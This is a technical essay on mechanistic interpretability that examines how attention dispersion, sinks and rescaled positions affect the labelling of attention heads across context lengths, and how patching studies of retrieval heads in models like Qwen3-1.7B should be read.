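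Dispersion can also change how heads rank against each other, because it doesn't affect them all equally. Compare the head above with a second one in which the needle scores 9 above the background and the first token, a sink, scores 9.5 above it. At 1,000 tokens, the first head gives the needle 0.75 of its weight and the second only 0.36, because the sink takes most of the rest. The two are equal at about 7,800 tokens, and at 128,000 the first gives the needle 0.023 and the second 0.054. As the background grows to outweigh the sink, the second head's larger gap between needle and background matters more. A method that keeps the top 16 heads by attention mass could therefore select different heads at 1,000 and 128,000 tokens, even though neither head has changed how it scores any token. Under the copy score, the first head would get credit at both lengths and the second at neither.

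### Crossing a threshold by arithmetic

The local share is even more sensitive to context length, because its 128-token window stays the same size as the text grows. If a head's local share is 0.8 at 8,000 tokens, its nearby tokens get four times as much weight as all the distant ones together. If the text then doubles, and the added tokens have the same average exponentiated score as the distant ones already there, the distant total doubles while the local total stays the same. The ratio of local to distant weight drops from 4:1 to 4:2, and the local share drops to 0.67. At 32,000 tokens the ratio is 4:4 and the local share is 0.5.

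Under Donhauser and colleagues' cut-off of 0.6, this head is local at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens and long-context at 32,000. The label changes at about 21,000 tokens. A researcher comparing the labels at 8,000 and 32,000 tokens would report that a local head had become a long-context head, although its scoring rule hadn't changed and no distant token's score had risen.

How soon a head crosses the cut-off depends on its starting local share. On the same assumption, a head with a local share of 0.65 at 8,000 tokens crosses before 10,000, while one that starts at 0.95 stays local until about 100,000. A model's share of long-context heads should therefore rise steadily with the length of the text even if every head keeps the same scoring rule. Whether the share rises faster or slower than this is more interesting than whether it rises at all.

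Ratios of attention weights can show whether a head's scores have changed or its weights have only dispersed over more tokens. The logarithm of the ratio between two tokens' weights equals the difference between their scores, however many other tokens there are. In the needle example, this difference is 8 in every row. For the local share, the corresponding quantity is the ratio of local to distant weight multiplied by the number of distant tokens. If this product stays constant as the text grows, dispersion accounts for the whole change in the label; otherwise, the scores have changed.

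Attention scores can change with context length for several reasons. Rotary encoding makes them depend on distance, so distant tokens may score lower or higher than nearer ones. The added text may be more or less relevant to the query. Above the first layer, a head's queries and keys come from running states already written to by earlier heads, whose attention also spreads out as the context grows.

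### Heads that spread and heads that stay sharp

Wang and colleagues measured the effective length of attention heads in Llama-3-8B on 1,024 samples of educational web text. Head 13 in the first layer has an effective length of a few hundred tokens, which grows roughly in proportion to the context. But the effective length of head 17 in layer 29, near the top of the model, stays between about 1 and 2 at every context length they tested.

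If a head's scores keep the same distribution as the text gets longer, dispersion implies that its effective length will grow linearly. Effective length is the square of the sum of the exponentiated scores, divided by the sum of their squares. Both sums grow in proportion to $n$, so the numerator grows as $n^2$ and the effective length grows as $n$.

The second head is consistent with this. An effective length of 2 at 8,000 tokens, the longest context Llama-3-8B was built for, requires one token to score about 9.9 above an even background. With that gap, the effective length would stay below 2 up to 8,000 tokens, then rise to about 55 at 128,000. An effective length that looks flat over a model's normal range can therefore still rise at longer contexts. A low effective length also doesn't show which token the head attends to, since a previous-token head, a retrieval head attending to its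 target and a head with a strong sink can all have effective lengths between 1 and 2.

The two heads illustrate Wang and colleagues' argument that different roles need opposite responses to length. A retrieval head's output should not change when irrelevant text is added to the context, and they prove that it changes little if the head's effective length changes little. A global aggregation head has to average over the entire text, for example to capture its overall topic, and it can approximate that average only if its effective length grows in proportion to the text. (Bick and colleagues' aggregation head, which picks out one line, is different.) Keeping effective length constant requires multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with length, roughly as $\ln n$, while letting it grow linearly requires that factor to stay bounded, so no single factor for the whole model can do both.

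The proof for averaging heads shows that their effective length must grow linearly with context. The proof for retrieval heads shows only that a constant effective length is sufficient for a stable output, although the paper describes it as a requirement. Both proofs concern a single layer with an idealised task. Still, they show that a head whose attention spreads out as the text grows may be performing its role rather than losing it.

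Training gives some support. In models that they trained from scratch, Wang and colleagues let every head learn its own scaling factor. The formula is

$$\lambda = \frac{(\ln(1+r))^{\gamma}}{\tau}$$

where $r$ is the context length divided by a fixed reference length (or 1, for texts shorter than that), and each head learns $\tau$ and $\gamma$. A head with $\gamma = 0$ doesn't sharpen with length at all. One head learned a value of 0.371 and kept a small, constant effective length. Another learned 0.019, and its effective length grew with the text. At eight times the reference length, the first head multiplies its scores by about 1.53 relative to the reference length, and the second by 1.02. Across the model, heads with a higher $\gamma$ had a shorter average effective length. When heads can choose how to respond to length, then, they do choose differently. Since the formula itself makes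 a higher $\gamma$ sharpen attention, the correlation adds less than the spread of learned values.

### When rescaled positions move a head's target

Attention weights can also change at long lengths for reasons other than dispersion. Developers often extend a model's context by altering its rotary encoding, which changes the scores directly. The simplest method, position interpolation, compresses the positions so that a long text fits into the range used in training. To go from 8,000 tokens to 64,000, it divides every position by 8.

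This suits a head that matches content far away, because the rotation angles stay within the range seen in training. It is a problem for a previous-token head, which has learned to give its highest score at the angle for a distance of one token. After the division, a distance of one token produces an eighth of that angle, and the original angle corresponds to a distance of eight tokens. The head's attention should therefore shift from the previous token towards tokens further back. Wang and colleagues make this argument against methods that rescale all heads alike.

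This argument is geometric, and how far a head's attention actually shifts depends on the method used to extend the context. Another common method raises the base of the rotary encoding. The fastest pair of coordinates turns 1 radian per token whatever the base, so the attention of a previous-token head that relies on the fastest pairs should hardly shift. Where attention does shift, the role change differs from the ones above, because the head attends to different tokens and the ratio between the weights of any two tokens changes. The shift can also affect short prompts, since the new angles apply at every length, and it would probably impair an induction head that depends on the previous-token head for its information.

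Wang and colleagues instead let each head learn its own rotation speeds and scaling. They froze the weights of Llama-3-8B, trained only these few parameters on 100 book samples, and tested the model on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tasks. At 64,000 tokens it scored 51.9, compared with 12.8 for YaRN, a widely used method that treats all heads alike. At 8,000 tokens it scored 82.1, almost the same as the original model's 82.4, while YaRN scored 75.8. The comparison somewhat favors the new method, which had 100 samples to adapt to while YaRN had none. But because the model's weights were frozen, a large part of YaRN's failure at 64,000 tokens must come from how positions and scaling affect the attention scores.

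The benefit was spread unevenly across heads. In the 135-million-parameter SmolLM2, Wang and colleagues reset one head at a time to its settings before this training. Resetting most heads barely changed the model's predictions on long text, but resetting a few had a clear effect. When they reset only the rotation speeds, the head with the highest copy score had the largest effect. Even so, no single head accounted for much of the total gain, so the adjustments seem to work together.

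### What happens to the sink

Dispersion should also affect sinks, since a sink is just a token with a high score. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. They averaged each head's attention to the first token over all query positions in a text, and counted the head as having a sink if the average exceeded a threshold. The share of heads with a sink tended to fall as the input got longer, and fell more clearly with higher thresholds.

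For their other experiments they therefore fixed the length at 64 tokens and the threshold at 0.3, partly because that threshold made the results less sensitive to length. With these settings, which cover only very short texts, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B and 92% of those in Llama-2-7B have a sink.

Part of the decline comes from averaging over queries. Early queries have few tokens to attend to, so the first token gets a large share of their attention by default. A head that always spreads its attention evenly gives the first token an average of 0.074 over a 64-token text and 0.007 over 1,024 tokens. This effect is too small to put a head above a threshold of 0.3 by itself, but it slightly raises every head's average at short lengths.

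In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) measured how much attention the 4,096th token gives to the first in Llama-2-7B, averaged over 256 texts. Outside the two bottom layers, the first token often received more than half of the 4,096th token's attention.

This is compatible with a sink that fades, by the same arithmetic. If all the other tokens score equally, the first token has to score about 8.3 higher to receive half the weight at 4,096 tokens. With the same gap, it receives 98.5% at 64 tokens. The sink would lose about half its share over that range but still be strong by either paper's standard. In a head whose first token scores only 4 higher than the rest, the sink's share would fall from 46% at 64 tokens to about 1% at 4,096. Gu and colleagues' measure falls as heads like this drop below the threshold.

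The gap of 8.3 fits less well with the Gemma measurements. A head's spread must be at least as large as the gap between its sink and the other tokens, but 8.3 is larger than the average spread that Veličković and colleagues found in either Gemma model. Either the Llama and Gemma models differ considerably, or the two experiments differ in an important way, such as the token at the start of the text.

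Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vector in Llama-3-8B has a much smaller norm than those of other tokens, so attention to the sink adds little to the head's output. In the example above, the other tokens together receive 1.5% of the weight at 64 tokens and 50% at 4,096. A head that appears to do nothing on a short prompt may therefore add considerably more on a long one, although the values of thousands of unrelated tokens may largely cancel out when averaged. The label "idle" is thus more likely than most to depend on the context length at which a researcher assigned it.

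The model depends on the sink's weight. Xiao and colleagues (2023) tested Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens while keeping only the latest 1,024 tokens in its cache. The model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly mattered. Deleting a token that holds half the weight doubles the weight of every other token, a far larger change than adding a few thousand tokens of ordinary text would cause.

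There is little direct evidence about sinks beyond about 128,000 tokens. If the gap stayed at 8.3, the sink's share would fall to 3% at 128,000 tokens and 0.4% at a million. For the sink to keep half the weight at a million tokens, the gap would have to rise to 13.8. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* reports that published sink measurements stop at 128,000 tokens, and that the developers of Kimi K3, a model with a million-token window, published benchmark scores but no sink measurements. The paper's own experiments use models of about one million parameters, and it illustrates its sink measure with a text of 160 tokens. It specifies a procedure for testing large released models and commits to running those tests, but doesn't report results from them. We therefore don't yet know whether sinks fade at a million tokens or whether models trained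 for such lengths learn larger gaps that maintain them.

### Sharpening the softmax, or replacing it

The most direct remedy for dispersion is to lower the temperature as the text grows, by multiplying the scores by a larger factor. The factor is often proportional to $\ln n$, because the score gap needed to maintain a given attention weight grows at that rate. In the needle example, a factor of 1 at 1,000 tokens becomes 1.70 at 128,000. The gap grows from 8 to 13.6, and the needle's weight rises from 0.75 to 0.87. Without the larger factor, the weight would fall to 0.023.

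The rule helps most in heads that were already sharp. A needle that starts with more than half the weight gains as the text grows, while one that starts with less still loses weight, but more slowly than it would without scaling. With a gap of 5 at 1,000 tokens, the needle's weight falls from 0.13 to 0.037 at 128,000, compared with 0.001 without scaling. The factor also sharpens attention to whichever token scores highest, which in a head with a sink is the sink. Averaging heads should not be sharpened at all. In a 430-million-parameter model, Wang and colleagues found that a fixed logarithmic rule averaged 50.6 on seven standard benchmarks, compared with 50.8 for no scaling and 51.2 for a learned factor per head. These differences are small, and the benchmarks are mostly short, so the results are better evidence of any harm from the fixed rule than of its benefit on long texts.

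Veličković and colleagues instead adjust the temperature according to the entropy of the head's weights, lowering it when attention is too diffuse. In their small model this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384. The modest gains suggest that dispersion was only part of the problem. As the set grows, the wrong item more often gets the highest score, and sharpening then makes the error worse. They did not apply the ready-made correction to a trained Gemma 2B, because Gemma often splits a number into several tokens and a head attending to a number shouldn't put all its weight on one of them. Fine-tuning the model with the correction in place improved its performance on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks. They call the method ad hoc and note that their theorem still applies to it.

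Some alternatives to softmax avoid this dilution. Softmax gives every token a positive weight, so in a long context the many small weights add up and shrink the needle's share. Sparsemax, introduced in 2016, subtracts a threshold from all the scores and sets any negative results to zero, with the threshold chosen so that the remaining weights sum to 1. If the needle scores 8 and every other token scores 0, the threshold is 7 and the needle gets a weight of exactly 1, whether the context has 1,000 tokens or a million. If all scores are equal, sparsemax spreads the weight evenly, so a head can still use it to average. Veličković and colleagues list sparse functions like this among the possible solutions, but note that such alternatives have not had as much success at scale as the standard transformer.

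Some remedies for sinks do little to reduce dispersion. One variant of the softmax adds 1 to the denominator, which lets a head give less than its full weight to the text. Xiao and colleagues explain in the 2023 paper that this is equivalent to adding a token whose key and value are all zeros. In a sum over 128,000 tokens, the extra 1 makes almost no difference to the needle's weight. Sigmoid attention computes each weight separately, without dividing by a total, so added tokens don't reduce the needle's weight. Gu and colleagues found no sinks in sigmoid-attention models of up to a billion parameters. But because the weights no longer sum to 1, the local share and every other label defined as a fraction of a head's attention would need a new definition.

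## Do the same heads carry retrieval at every length?

Adding text shrinks a head's attention weights even when it scores the earlier tokens as before, so attention weights alone can't show whether a model relies on the same heads for retrieval at 4,000 and at 100,000 tokens. Causal tests give better evidence because they measure how much the model's answer changes when a researcher alters a head's output. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen et al., 2026) ran such a test on all 448 heads of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model from Alibaba with 28 layers of 16 heads, and compared the results at several context lengths.

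They wanted to turn the model into a hybrid in which a minority of heads keep full attention and the rest use linear attention, which compresses all earlier text into a fixed-size memory and takes less compute. Patching requires separate runs of the model for each head, which is slow on long prompts, so they needed to know whether a ranking of heads made on short prompts would also hold for long ones.

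### Scoring heads by patching

Each test example is a pair of needle prompts that differ only in the value the model has to find. For example, the warehouse code might be 48213 in the first prompt and 70956 in the second. The two values have the same type and number of tokens, so the rest of the text stays in the same position.

The researchers measure how strongly the model prefers the right value with a logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token, and the logit difference is the right token's logit minus the wrong one's. For an answer of several tokens, they average the differences and give each token 0.9 times the influence of the one before it. If $m(x)$ is this average on the original prompt $x$, $m(x')$ is the average on the altered prompt $x'$, and $m_h(x)$ is the average on the original prompt after head $h$'s output has been swapped for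 its output on the altered one, then

$$\text{patching score}(h) = \frac{m(x) - m_h(x)}{m(x) - m(x')}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 8 on the original prompt and −8 on the altered one, where the other code has the higher logit. If patching one head lowers the difference from 8 to 7.2, the head's score is 0.8 divided by the full gap of 16, or 0.05. Patching a head with a score of 0.5 would alone reduce the difference to 0, giving the two codes equal logits.

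When Tan and colleagues patch a head, they hold the outputs of all heads in later layers at their original values. Otherwise a later head could compensate for the change, and the patched head would look less important than it is. The altered output can then reach the answer only through the residual stream and the later feed-forward networks, so the score measures the head's direct effect.

A head can also matter indirectly, by passing information to a head that writes the answer. Tan and colleagues use path patching to find such heads. They run the altered prompt, record what an earlier head sends to the high-scoring heads, and insert only that information into a run on the original prompt. They then repeat the process, using the earlier heads that mattered as the new targets. For needle retrieval, two rounds captured almost all of the effect, so the chain of heads seems to be short.

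Tan and colleagues score heads on five needle tests from RULER, three with a single needle and two with several. Each test has eight pairs of prompts, with a standard length of 4,000 tokens. A head's score is the larger of its direct and indirect scores. To rank heads for the hybrid, they multiply this score by the share of tests in which the head scores at least 0.01, which favors heads that matter for several kinds of needle, and then combine the result with a similar score for general ability. To analyze retrieval itself, they pool the five tests, so a head counts if it matters in any of them.

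### The top 32 heads at different lengths

Rankings can differ between lengths simply because each is based on a small sample, so Tan and colleagues first checked how many samples they needed. A ranking from six samples had a rank correlation of 0.92 with a ranking from 32 samples, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation hardly improved beyond about 12 samples.

They then compared rankings from other lengths with the 16,000-token ranking. They describe the top 32 heads as "well preserved" over a wide range of lengths, although exact ranks drift at intermediate lengths. They attribute the noisy ranks to redundancy, because several heads can do similar work, and they rely on the set of top heads rather than their order.

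The Jaccard index again measures the overlap between sets of heads. Two random sets of 32 heads out of 448 would share $32 \times 32/448$, or about 2.3 heads, on average, which gives an expected Jaccard index of about 0.04.

| Heads shared by two sets of 32 | Head overlap (Jaccard index) |
|---|---|
| 2.3 (average for random sets) | about 0.04 |
| 7 | 0.12 |
| 16 | 0.33 |
| 24 | 0.60 |
| 30 | 0.88 |
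| 31 | 0.94 |

Random sets would share seven or more heads less than 1% of the time, so even an overlap of 0.12 would be clear evidence that the sets are related. But two rankings of heads in the same model on the same task should overlap more than chance anyway, so a more useful baseline is the overlap between two samples at the same length. This was roughly 0.7 for the query-focused score of Zhang and colleagues, which they computed on a different model and with sets of 64. There would be no sign that length matters if the overlap across lengths matched the same-length baseline, but an overlap of 0.4 would mean that length matters a lot, even though it is ten times the chance level.

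### How much change a high overlap can hide

The overlap counts every head in the set equally, although some matter far more than others. In the knockout test described below, removing about 1% of the model's heads (four or five) made retrieval collapse. If two of the top four heads at 4,000 tokens dropped out of the top 32 at 16,000 and two others replaced them, the overlap would still be 0.88. If those two heads only fell to the bottom of the top 32, the overlap would be 1. The rank drift therefore deserves more attention than the stable set suggests, at least if it affects the top heads. Drift among the hundreds of heads with scores near zero would mean very little.

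The patching score also measures a head's share of the model's total preference, not its absolute effect. If the gap between the two prompts shrinks from 16 to 8 at a longer context, and the head's effect shrinks from 0.8 to 0.4, its score stays at 0.05. All the retrieval heads could therefore weaken together, as we would expect from dispersion, without any change in the scores or the set.

The reference length of 16,000 tokens also limits what the comparison can show. Qwen3-1.7B has a native context of 32,000 tokens, and at 16,000 it finds 99.9% of single needles and 97.8% in the tests with several needles. At 64,000 tokens it still finds 98% of single needles, but accuracy with several falls to 42%, and at 128,000 both are zero. A match with the 16,000-token set therefore shows that the model uses similar heads while the task is easy, but not what happens to those heads when retrieval begins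 to fail, where a change of roles would matter most in practice.

### 29 critical heads and 407 replaceable ones

Tan and colleagues also sorted the heads into roles by their average score across context lengths. They call 29 heads (6.5%) critical for long contexts because they average at least 0.01, and 407 (91%) replaceable because they average below 0.005. The other 12 fall in between.

Each of the last nine layers contains at least one critical head and some replaceable ones, which is the main argument for choosing individual heads rather than whole layers when building a hybrid.

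"Critical" is a strong word for a head with a score of 0.01. In the example above, that score would mean lowering the logit difference from 8 to 7.84, which would not change the answer. Tan and colleagues also apply the cut-off to the absolute value of the score, so a head that works against the correct answer can count as critical.

As with the copy score, an average of importance over lengths can't show whether a head matters at every length or only at one. But Tan and colleagues also map all the heads and mark which ones become more or less important as the context grows. A head can therefore keep its label while the model comes to depend on it more or less. This is strictly a change with length, since the model's weights and the task stay the same.

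The "replaceable" label has a deeper problem. The two paired prompts contain the same question and the same sentence around the needle, and only the value differs. A head that helps the model locate the sentence about the warehouse code, but carries no information about the digits, has nearly the same output on both prompts. Swapping one output for the other changes almost nothing, so the head scores near zero even though the model might fail completely without it. This kind of patching score finds the heads that carry the value but can miss heads that direct other heads to the right place.

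The right place probably gets harder to find as the context grows, because there are more tokens to search and more that resemble the target. Copying five digits is no harder in a long text than in a short one. If length changes which heads search for the target, these scores could easily fail to show it.

A shortcut in the method adds a smaller risk. Tan and colleagues first patch all the heads in a layer together, then score individual heads only in the layers where this has an effect. If two heads in a layer push the answer in opposite directions, their effects could cancel out, and the method might skip both.

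### What happens when the heads are removed

Tan and colleagues checked the scores against the answers the model wrote as they knocked out heads in order of importance. Knocking out the top few reduced accuracy from near perfect to a small fraction, and knocking out more brought it towards zero. When they knocked out the same number of random heads, accuracy stayed near perfect for the first several and was always far higher than with the important heads knocked out.

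This confirms that the top-ranked heads carry the answer in this model. The contrast with random heads is less informative, because each knockout replaces a head's output with its output from the altered prompt while the model reads the text. A top-ranked head then supplies the wrong code, which is more harmful than supplying nothing. Most random heads carry no information about the code, so the swap barely changes their outputs and is unlikely to make the model fail. The result therefore doesn't show that the model could do without those heads. The test also varies the number of heads, not the context length, so it doesn't directly test whether the top few are the same at every length.

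Masking switches a head off completely, which avoids the problem of inserting a wrong answer. To study the effect of length, a researcher can mask one fixed set of heads and run the needle test at many lengths. If other heads take over retrieval in long texts, masking the fixed set should do much less damage there.

Zhang and colleagues masked the top 32 query-focused heads in Llama-3.1-8B, about 3% of the total, and report near-complete failure on the needle test. Because the test covers a grid of lengths and needle depths, this is good evidence that the model needs at least some of these heads throughout the tested range. The evidence would be weaker for the copy-score heads, because masking them does less damage.

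But masking 32 heads together can't show whether the same ones matter at every length. Ten of them might be essential at 10,000 tokens and a different ten at 100,000, and masking all 32 would make the model fail at both. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to mask smaller groups or single heads at each length. The test also can't show whether heads outside the set become necessary in longer texts.

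The masking results of Wu and colleagues suggest that retrieval heads divide the work of copying the needle. With only some of these heads masked, a model might mention the sandwich but leave out Dolores Park. Some heads copied the whole needle sentence, while others responded only to a phrase such as "in Dolores Park". Twelve heads copied part of the needle in every test and form a stable core by that measure. The activity of the others varied with the tokens and the context. Because the tests changed both the context length and the needle's position, this variation can't be attributed to length alone.

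The effect also extends beyond needle tests. On questions whose answers appear in a given text, masking 50 retrieval heads in a Mistral 7B model lowered the F1 score, which measures how closely the words of an answer match the reference answer, from about 56 to 47.5, and masking 100 lowered it to 32.3. Masking random heads made almost no difference. Random masking is a fairer control in this test than in the knockout test, because every masked head loses its whole output.

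Wu and colleagues also examined retrieval heads when a model failed without any masking. Sometimes the heads attended to only part of the needle, and the answer was incomplete. Other times they attended to the first tokens of the text, and the model made something up. Since models fail more often in long contexts, these failures could be mistaken for a role change. A head that retrieves at 5,000 tokens could appear sink-dominated at 80,000, but it may have kept its function and received a poor query from earlier layers. Comparisons between lengths should therefore separate correct answers from wrong ones.

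### Do heads chosen on short texts work on long ones?

If the same heads carry retrieval at all lengths, a set selected on short texts should also be useful on long ones. Zhang and colleagues report that query-focused heads identified at 32,000 tokens transfer well to 128,000-token tasks. This supports reusing the heads on longer texts, but it does not establish that the same heads carry retrieval at both lengths. Selecting again at 128,000 tokens might give a partly different set that works as well or better.

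Tan and colleagues scored heads at 4,000 tokens and tested their hybrids at up to 256,000, a wider gap in length. In one experiment they kept full attention in 112 of the 448 heads and converted the rest to linear attention. They compared several ways of choosing the 112, then trained each hybrid in the same way. The table gives accuracy on the single-needle tests.

| Choice of full-attention heads | 16,000 to 32,000 tokens | 64,000 to 256,000 tokens |
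|---|---|---|
| Highest scores in the whole model | 98.7 | 81.7 |
| Highest scores within each layer | 91.1 | 65.2 |
| Random within each layer | 87.1 | 65.3 |
| Random in the whole model | 59.4 | 33.0 |

Choosing the highest-scoring heads from anywhere in the model clearly worked best, and the advantage persisted at up to 64 times the context length used for scoring. Tan and colleagues take this as support for their selection method, and it is convincing as an engineering result.

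In the two middle rows, however, where the number of heads in each layer was held constant, choosing heads by score was better than choosing at random up to 32,000 tokens but no better from 64,000 upwards. Similarly, in the tests with several needles, choosing by score gave 35.1 against 27.7 for random choice at the shorter lengths, and 16.0 against 17.4 at the longer ones. So on long texts, the benefit of the scores seems to have come mostly from giving more full attention to the right layers, and little from picking the right heads within a layer.

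One possible explanation is that the heads that score highest at 4,000 tokens are not the ones that matter most at 128,000. Another is that training let whichever heads kept full attention take over retrieval, so the heads' original roles no longer matter much. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the hybrids were trained further and use a different position encoding from the original model. I put less weight on the second explanation than I otherwise would because the random choice of heads did not match the scored one at the shorter lengths.

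The training runs were also noisy. When Tan and colleagues reduced the number of full-attention heads from 112 to 56, accuracy at the shorter lengths fell from 98.7 to 81.4, but with about 45 heads it was 89.1. Differences of a few points between two hybrids therefore mean little.

Even so, these smaller hybrids raise doubts about whether all 407 "replaceable" heads can be replaced. The hybrid with 45 full-attention heads had more than the 29 critical ones, yet its accuracy from 64,000 tokens upwards fell to 60.6, about 21 points below the hybrid with 112. Tan and colleagues acknowledge the gap and suggest that the importance scores may be incomplete, or that training can't yet preserve the model's abilities with so few full-attention heads. The heads that locate the needle without carrying its value would fit the first explanation.

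### One small model and one kind of task

The evidence for a stable set of heads comes mainly from needle tests on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues note that specialisation may shift in larger models and other architectures. Even among their five needle tests, the critical sets agreed best for numbers and diverged for long random identifiers. A task requiring evidence from a whole document to be combined could depend on quite different heads.

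Results from one model may not carry over to another of similar size either. In *Different Heads, Same Fragile Tasks*, Anand, Ilanyan and colleagues studied three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on eight tasks that involved extracting facts from company filings. They ranked the query-focused heads for each task, then removed the top heads for one task and measured accuracy on all eight. Within a model, this lowered accuracy broadly across tasks. But how much removing a task's heads lowered accuracy in one model explained only 2% to 15% of the variation in another.

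After removing the query-focused heads, they also restored the heads' original outputs, which recovered a substantial to nearly full share of the answer's lost log-probability. Restoring low-ranked heads, random heads or other heads from the same layers did not have this effect. This strongly supports the claim that the query-focused heads carry answer information. The experiment compares tasks and models rather than lengths, but repeating it at several lengths would show whether restoring one fixed set of heads always recovers a similar share.

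### Backup heads

A backup head contributes little to a task while another head performs it, but takes over when that head fails. Tan and colleagues list backup heads as a reason that testing a single head can underestimate its importance.

Their scoring method prevents part of this by freezing the later heads, but it then measures only which heads the model is using and can miss others the model could use. A backup head that is inactive on the original prompt stays inactive during the test, so it gets a low score and may count as replaceable.

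This matters for length because a longer context can weaken a main head without any intervention. Suppose head A retrieves the needle at 4,000 tokens, and head B, in a later layer, contributes only when A's signal is weak. At 64,000 tokens, A's attention has spread over the added text and B supplies most of the answer. Accuracy is the same at both lengths, so the needle test doesn't detect the change. If B replaces A in the top 32 and the other 31 heads stay, the overlap is 0.94. If B was already in the top 32 and no head drops out, the overlap is 1.

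The opposite mistake is to take a rising patching score as evidence that a head is doing something new. Suppose B always contributes a little, and its share grows only because A weakens. B's patching score then rises with length because the model depends more on B, even though B still applies the same rule to the same information.

The knockout results suggest some limit on how much backup heads can compensate, since removing only the top few heads made Qwen3-1.7B fail. But those heads were supplying a wrong value, and a backup that responds to a missing signal might not respond to a false one. A better test would switch off the main heads at each length, rescore the remaining heads, and compare the main and backup sets across lengths. If both sets kept the same heads and only their relative contributions changed with length, the model would have a stable group of retrieval heads.

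## Is it the length that changes a head's role, or the query, the step and the task?

A short prompt and a long one rarely differ only in length. In the usual needle test, the distance between the needle and the question also grows. A needle halfway through a 1,000-token text is 500 tokens from the question, while one halfway through a 50,000-token text is 25,000 tokens away. A longer natural text also tends to contain more sentences that resemble the needle. Short and long benchmarks usually use different questions too, which gives the heads different queries. Any of these differences can change what a head attends to, and a researcher who records only the prompt length will attribute the change to length.

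### The same text with a different question

Donhauser and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that the query matters. They applied their local-share cut-off to Llama-3-8B separately for each query. Some heads were local more than 95% of the time, and some less than half the time. The rest fell in between and switched labels as the query changed.

These switches affect how many heads can do without distant text. With one fixed label per head, Donhauser and colleagues could treat up to 60% of heads as local without hurting performance. With a new label for each query, they could treat up to 90% as local. Suppose 60% of heads never need distant text and the other 40% need it for a quarter of all tokens. With fixed labels, those 40% need full attention for every token. With per-query labels, they can be treated as local for three quarters of tokens, which raises the average share of local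 heads by 30 points to 90%. The gain depends on the tasks. For Llama, it was about 20 points on RULER's synthetic tasks but only 5 to 10 on LongBench, which includes more natural questions about long documents.

In another test, Donhauser and colleagues kept the long context of a RULER question-answering task but replaced the question with "Can you describe LLMs in a few sentences?", which the model can answer without the context. Heads in the first layer still attended to the whole text, but heads in the other layers were almost always local. On the original RULER tasks, long-context heads appeared in every layer. A researcher who used the original question on long prompts and the replacement on short ones would mistake a large effect of the question for an effect of length.

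Heads' labels also vary within one answer. In a task where the model lists the most frequent words in a text, all the answers follow the same template. As the model wrote these answers, the share of local heads varied widely from token to token.

### Estimating distant attention

Computing the local share takes a head's full attention weights, so it can't save any computation. Donhauser and colleagues therefore replaced the sum over distant tokens with an estimate. If there are $T_d$ distant tokens with scores $s_j$, and these scores have mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

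$$\sum_{j \in \text{distant}} e^{s_j} \approx T_d\, e^{\mu + \sigma^2/2}$$

This estimate would be exact on average if the scores followed a normal distribution. The variance appears because exponentiation gives the highest scores far more influence than the lowest. Both $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ depend only on the current query and the mean and covariance of the distant keys, so the estimate doesn't take more computation as the text gets longer.

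The formula also separates length from query. Length enters directly through $T_d$, while the query enters through $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. Writing $A$ for the sum of the exponentiated scores in the local window, the estimate labels a head local when

$$\ln A \ge \ln T_d + \mu + \sigma^2/2 + \ln 1.5$$

where the last term comes from the cut-off of 0.6. Doubling the number of distant tokens adds 0.69 to the right-hand side. A query that raises the standard deviation of the scores from 2 to 2.32 adds the same amount. So a fairly small change in the query can have the same effect on the label as doubling the text.

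In two RULER tasks with 8,000-token prompts, the estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. The local and distant sums differed by average factors of about 16 and 31, so for most labels the gap was much larger than the error. For the heads that most often attend to distant text, the sums differed by a factor of only 3 to 6, and the error rose to a factor of about 2.

The estimate is also likely to miss a head that attends to one distant token. Suppose that 8,000 distant tokens have scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, except for one needle token, which scores 12. The estimate for the distant sum is about 13,000, but the needle alone contributes about 163,000. If the local sum is 40,000, the estimated local share is 0.75 and the true share is below 0.2. Donhauser and colleagues compared the estimate with the full weights and found that it wrongly labelled heads as local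 more often than as long-context, at least among heads that switch.

The results were most reliable when the key statistics came from a text of random words instead of the actual prompt, so the background keys seem to depend little on what the text is about. But performance fell sharply when the random text was longer than the prompt, so these statistics do depend on position. This is a direct sign that length has an effect beyond increasing the number of tokens that share the attention.

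### From one token to the next

*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* tracks the copying heads token by token through an answer. The needle was "The magic word is" followed by a random identifier of 32 hexadecimal digits and four hyphens. At each step, a head scored 1 (active) if it copied the current token by the copy score's criterion, and 0 otherwise.

In Llama-3.1-8B, 238 of the 1,024 heads were active at some step, but only about 13 were active at a time. The active set had an average overlap of 0.35 with the 20 heads that ranked highest over many steps, and 0.28 with the active set at the neighbouring step. For sets of average size, an overlap of 0.28 means that fewer than six of the 13 heads stay active from one token to the next. The total of 238 is less surprising given how many heads copied a needle token at least once in Wu and colleagues' tests.

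The paper also argues that the active heads do not simply rotate within a slightly larger fixed set, because the overlap (Jaccard index) falls further as the fixed set grows, to 0.21 with the top 50 heads and 0.1236 with the top 100. But the Jaccard index has to fall when one set becomes much larger than the other. An average of 12.97 heads are active, so even if all of them were in the top 100, the overlap would be 12.97/100, or 0.1297. The reported overlap is 95% of that maximum, and the other four models in the paper show the same pattern.

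| Model | Active heads per step | Highest possible overlap with top 100 | Reported overlap | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.97 | 0.130 | 0.124 | 95% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.69 | 0.097 | 0.096 | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.18 | 0.202 | 0.180 | 89% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.20 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 99% |
| Phi-4-mini | 6.13 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 99% |

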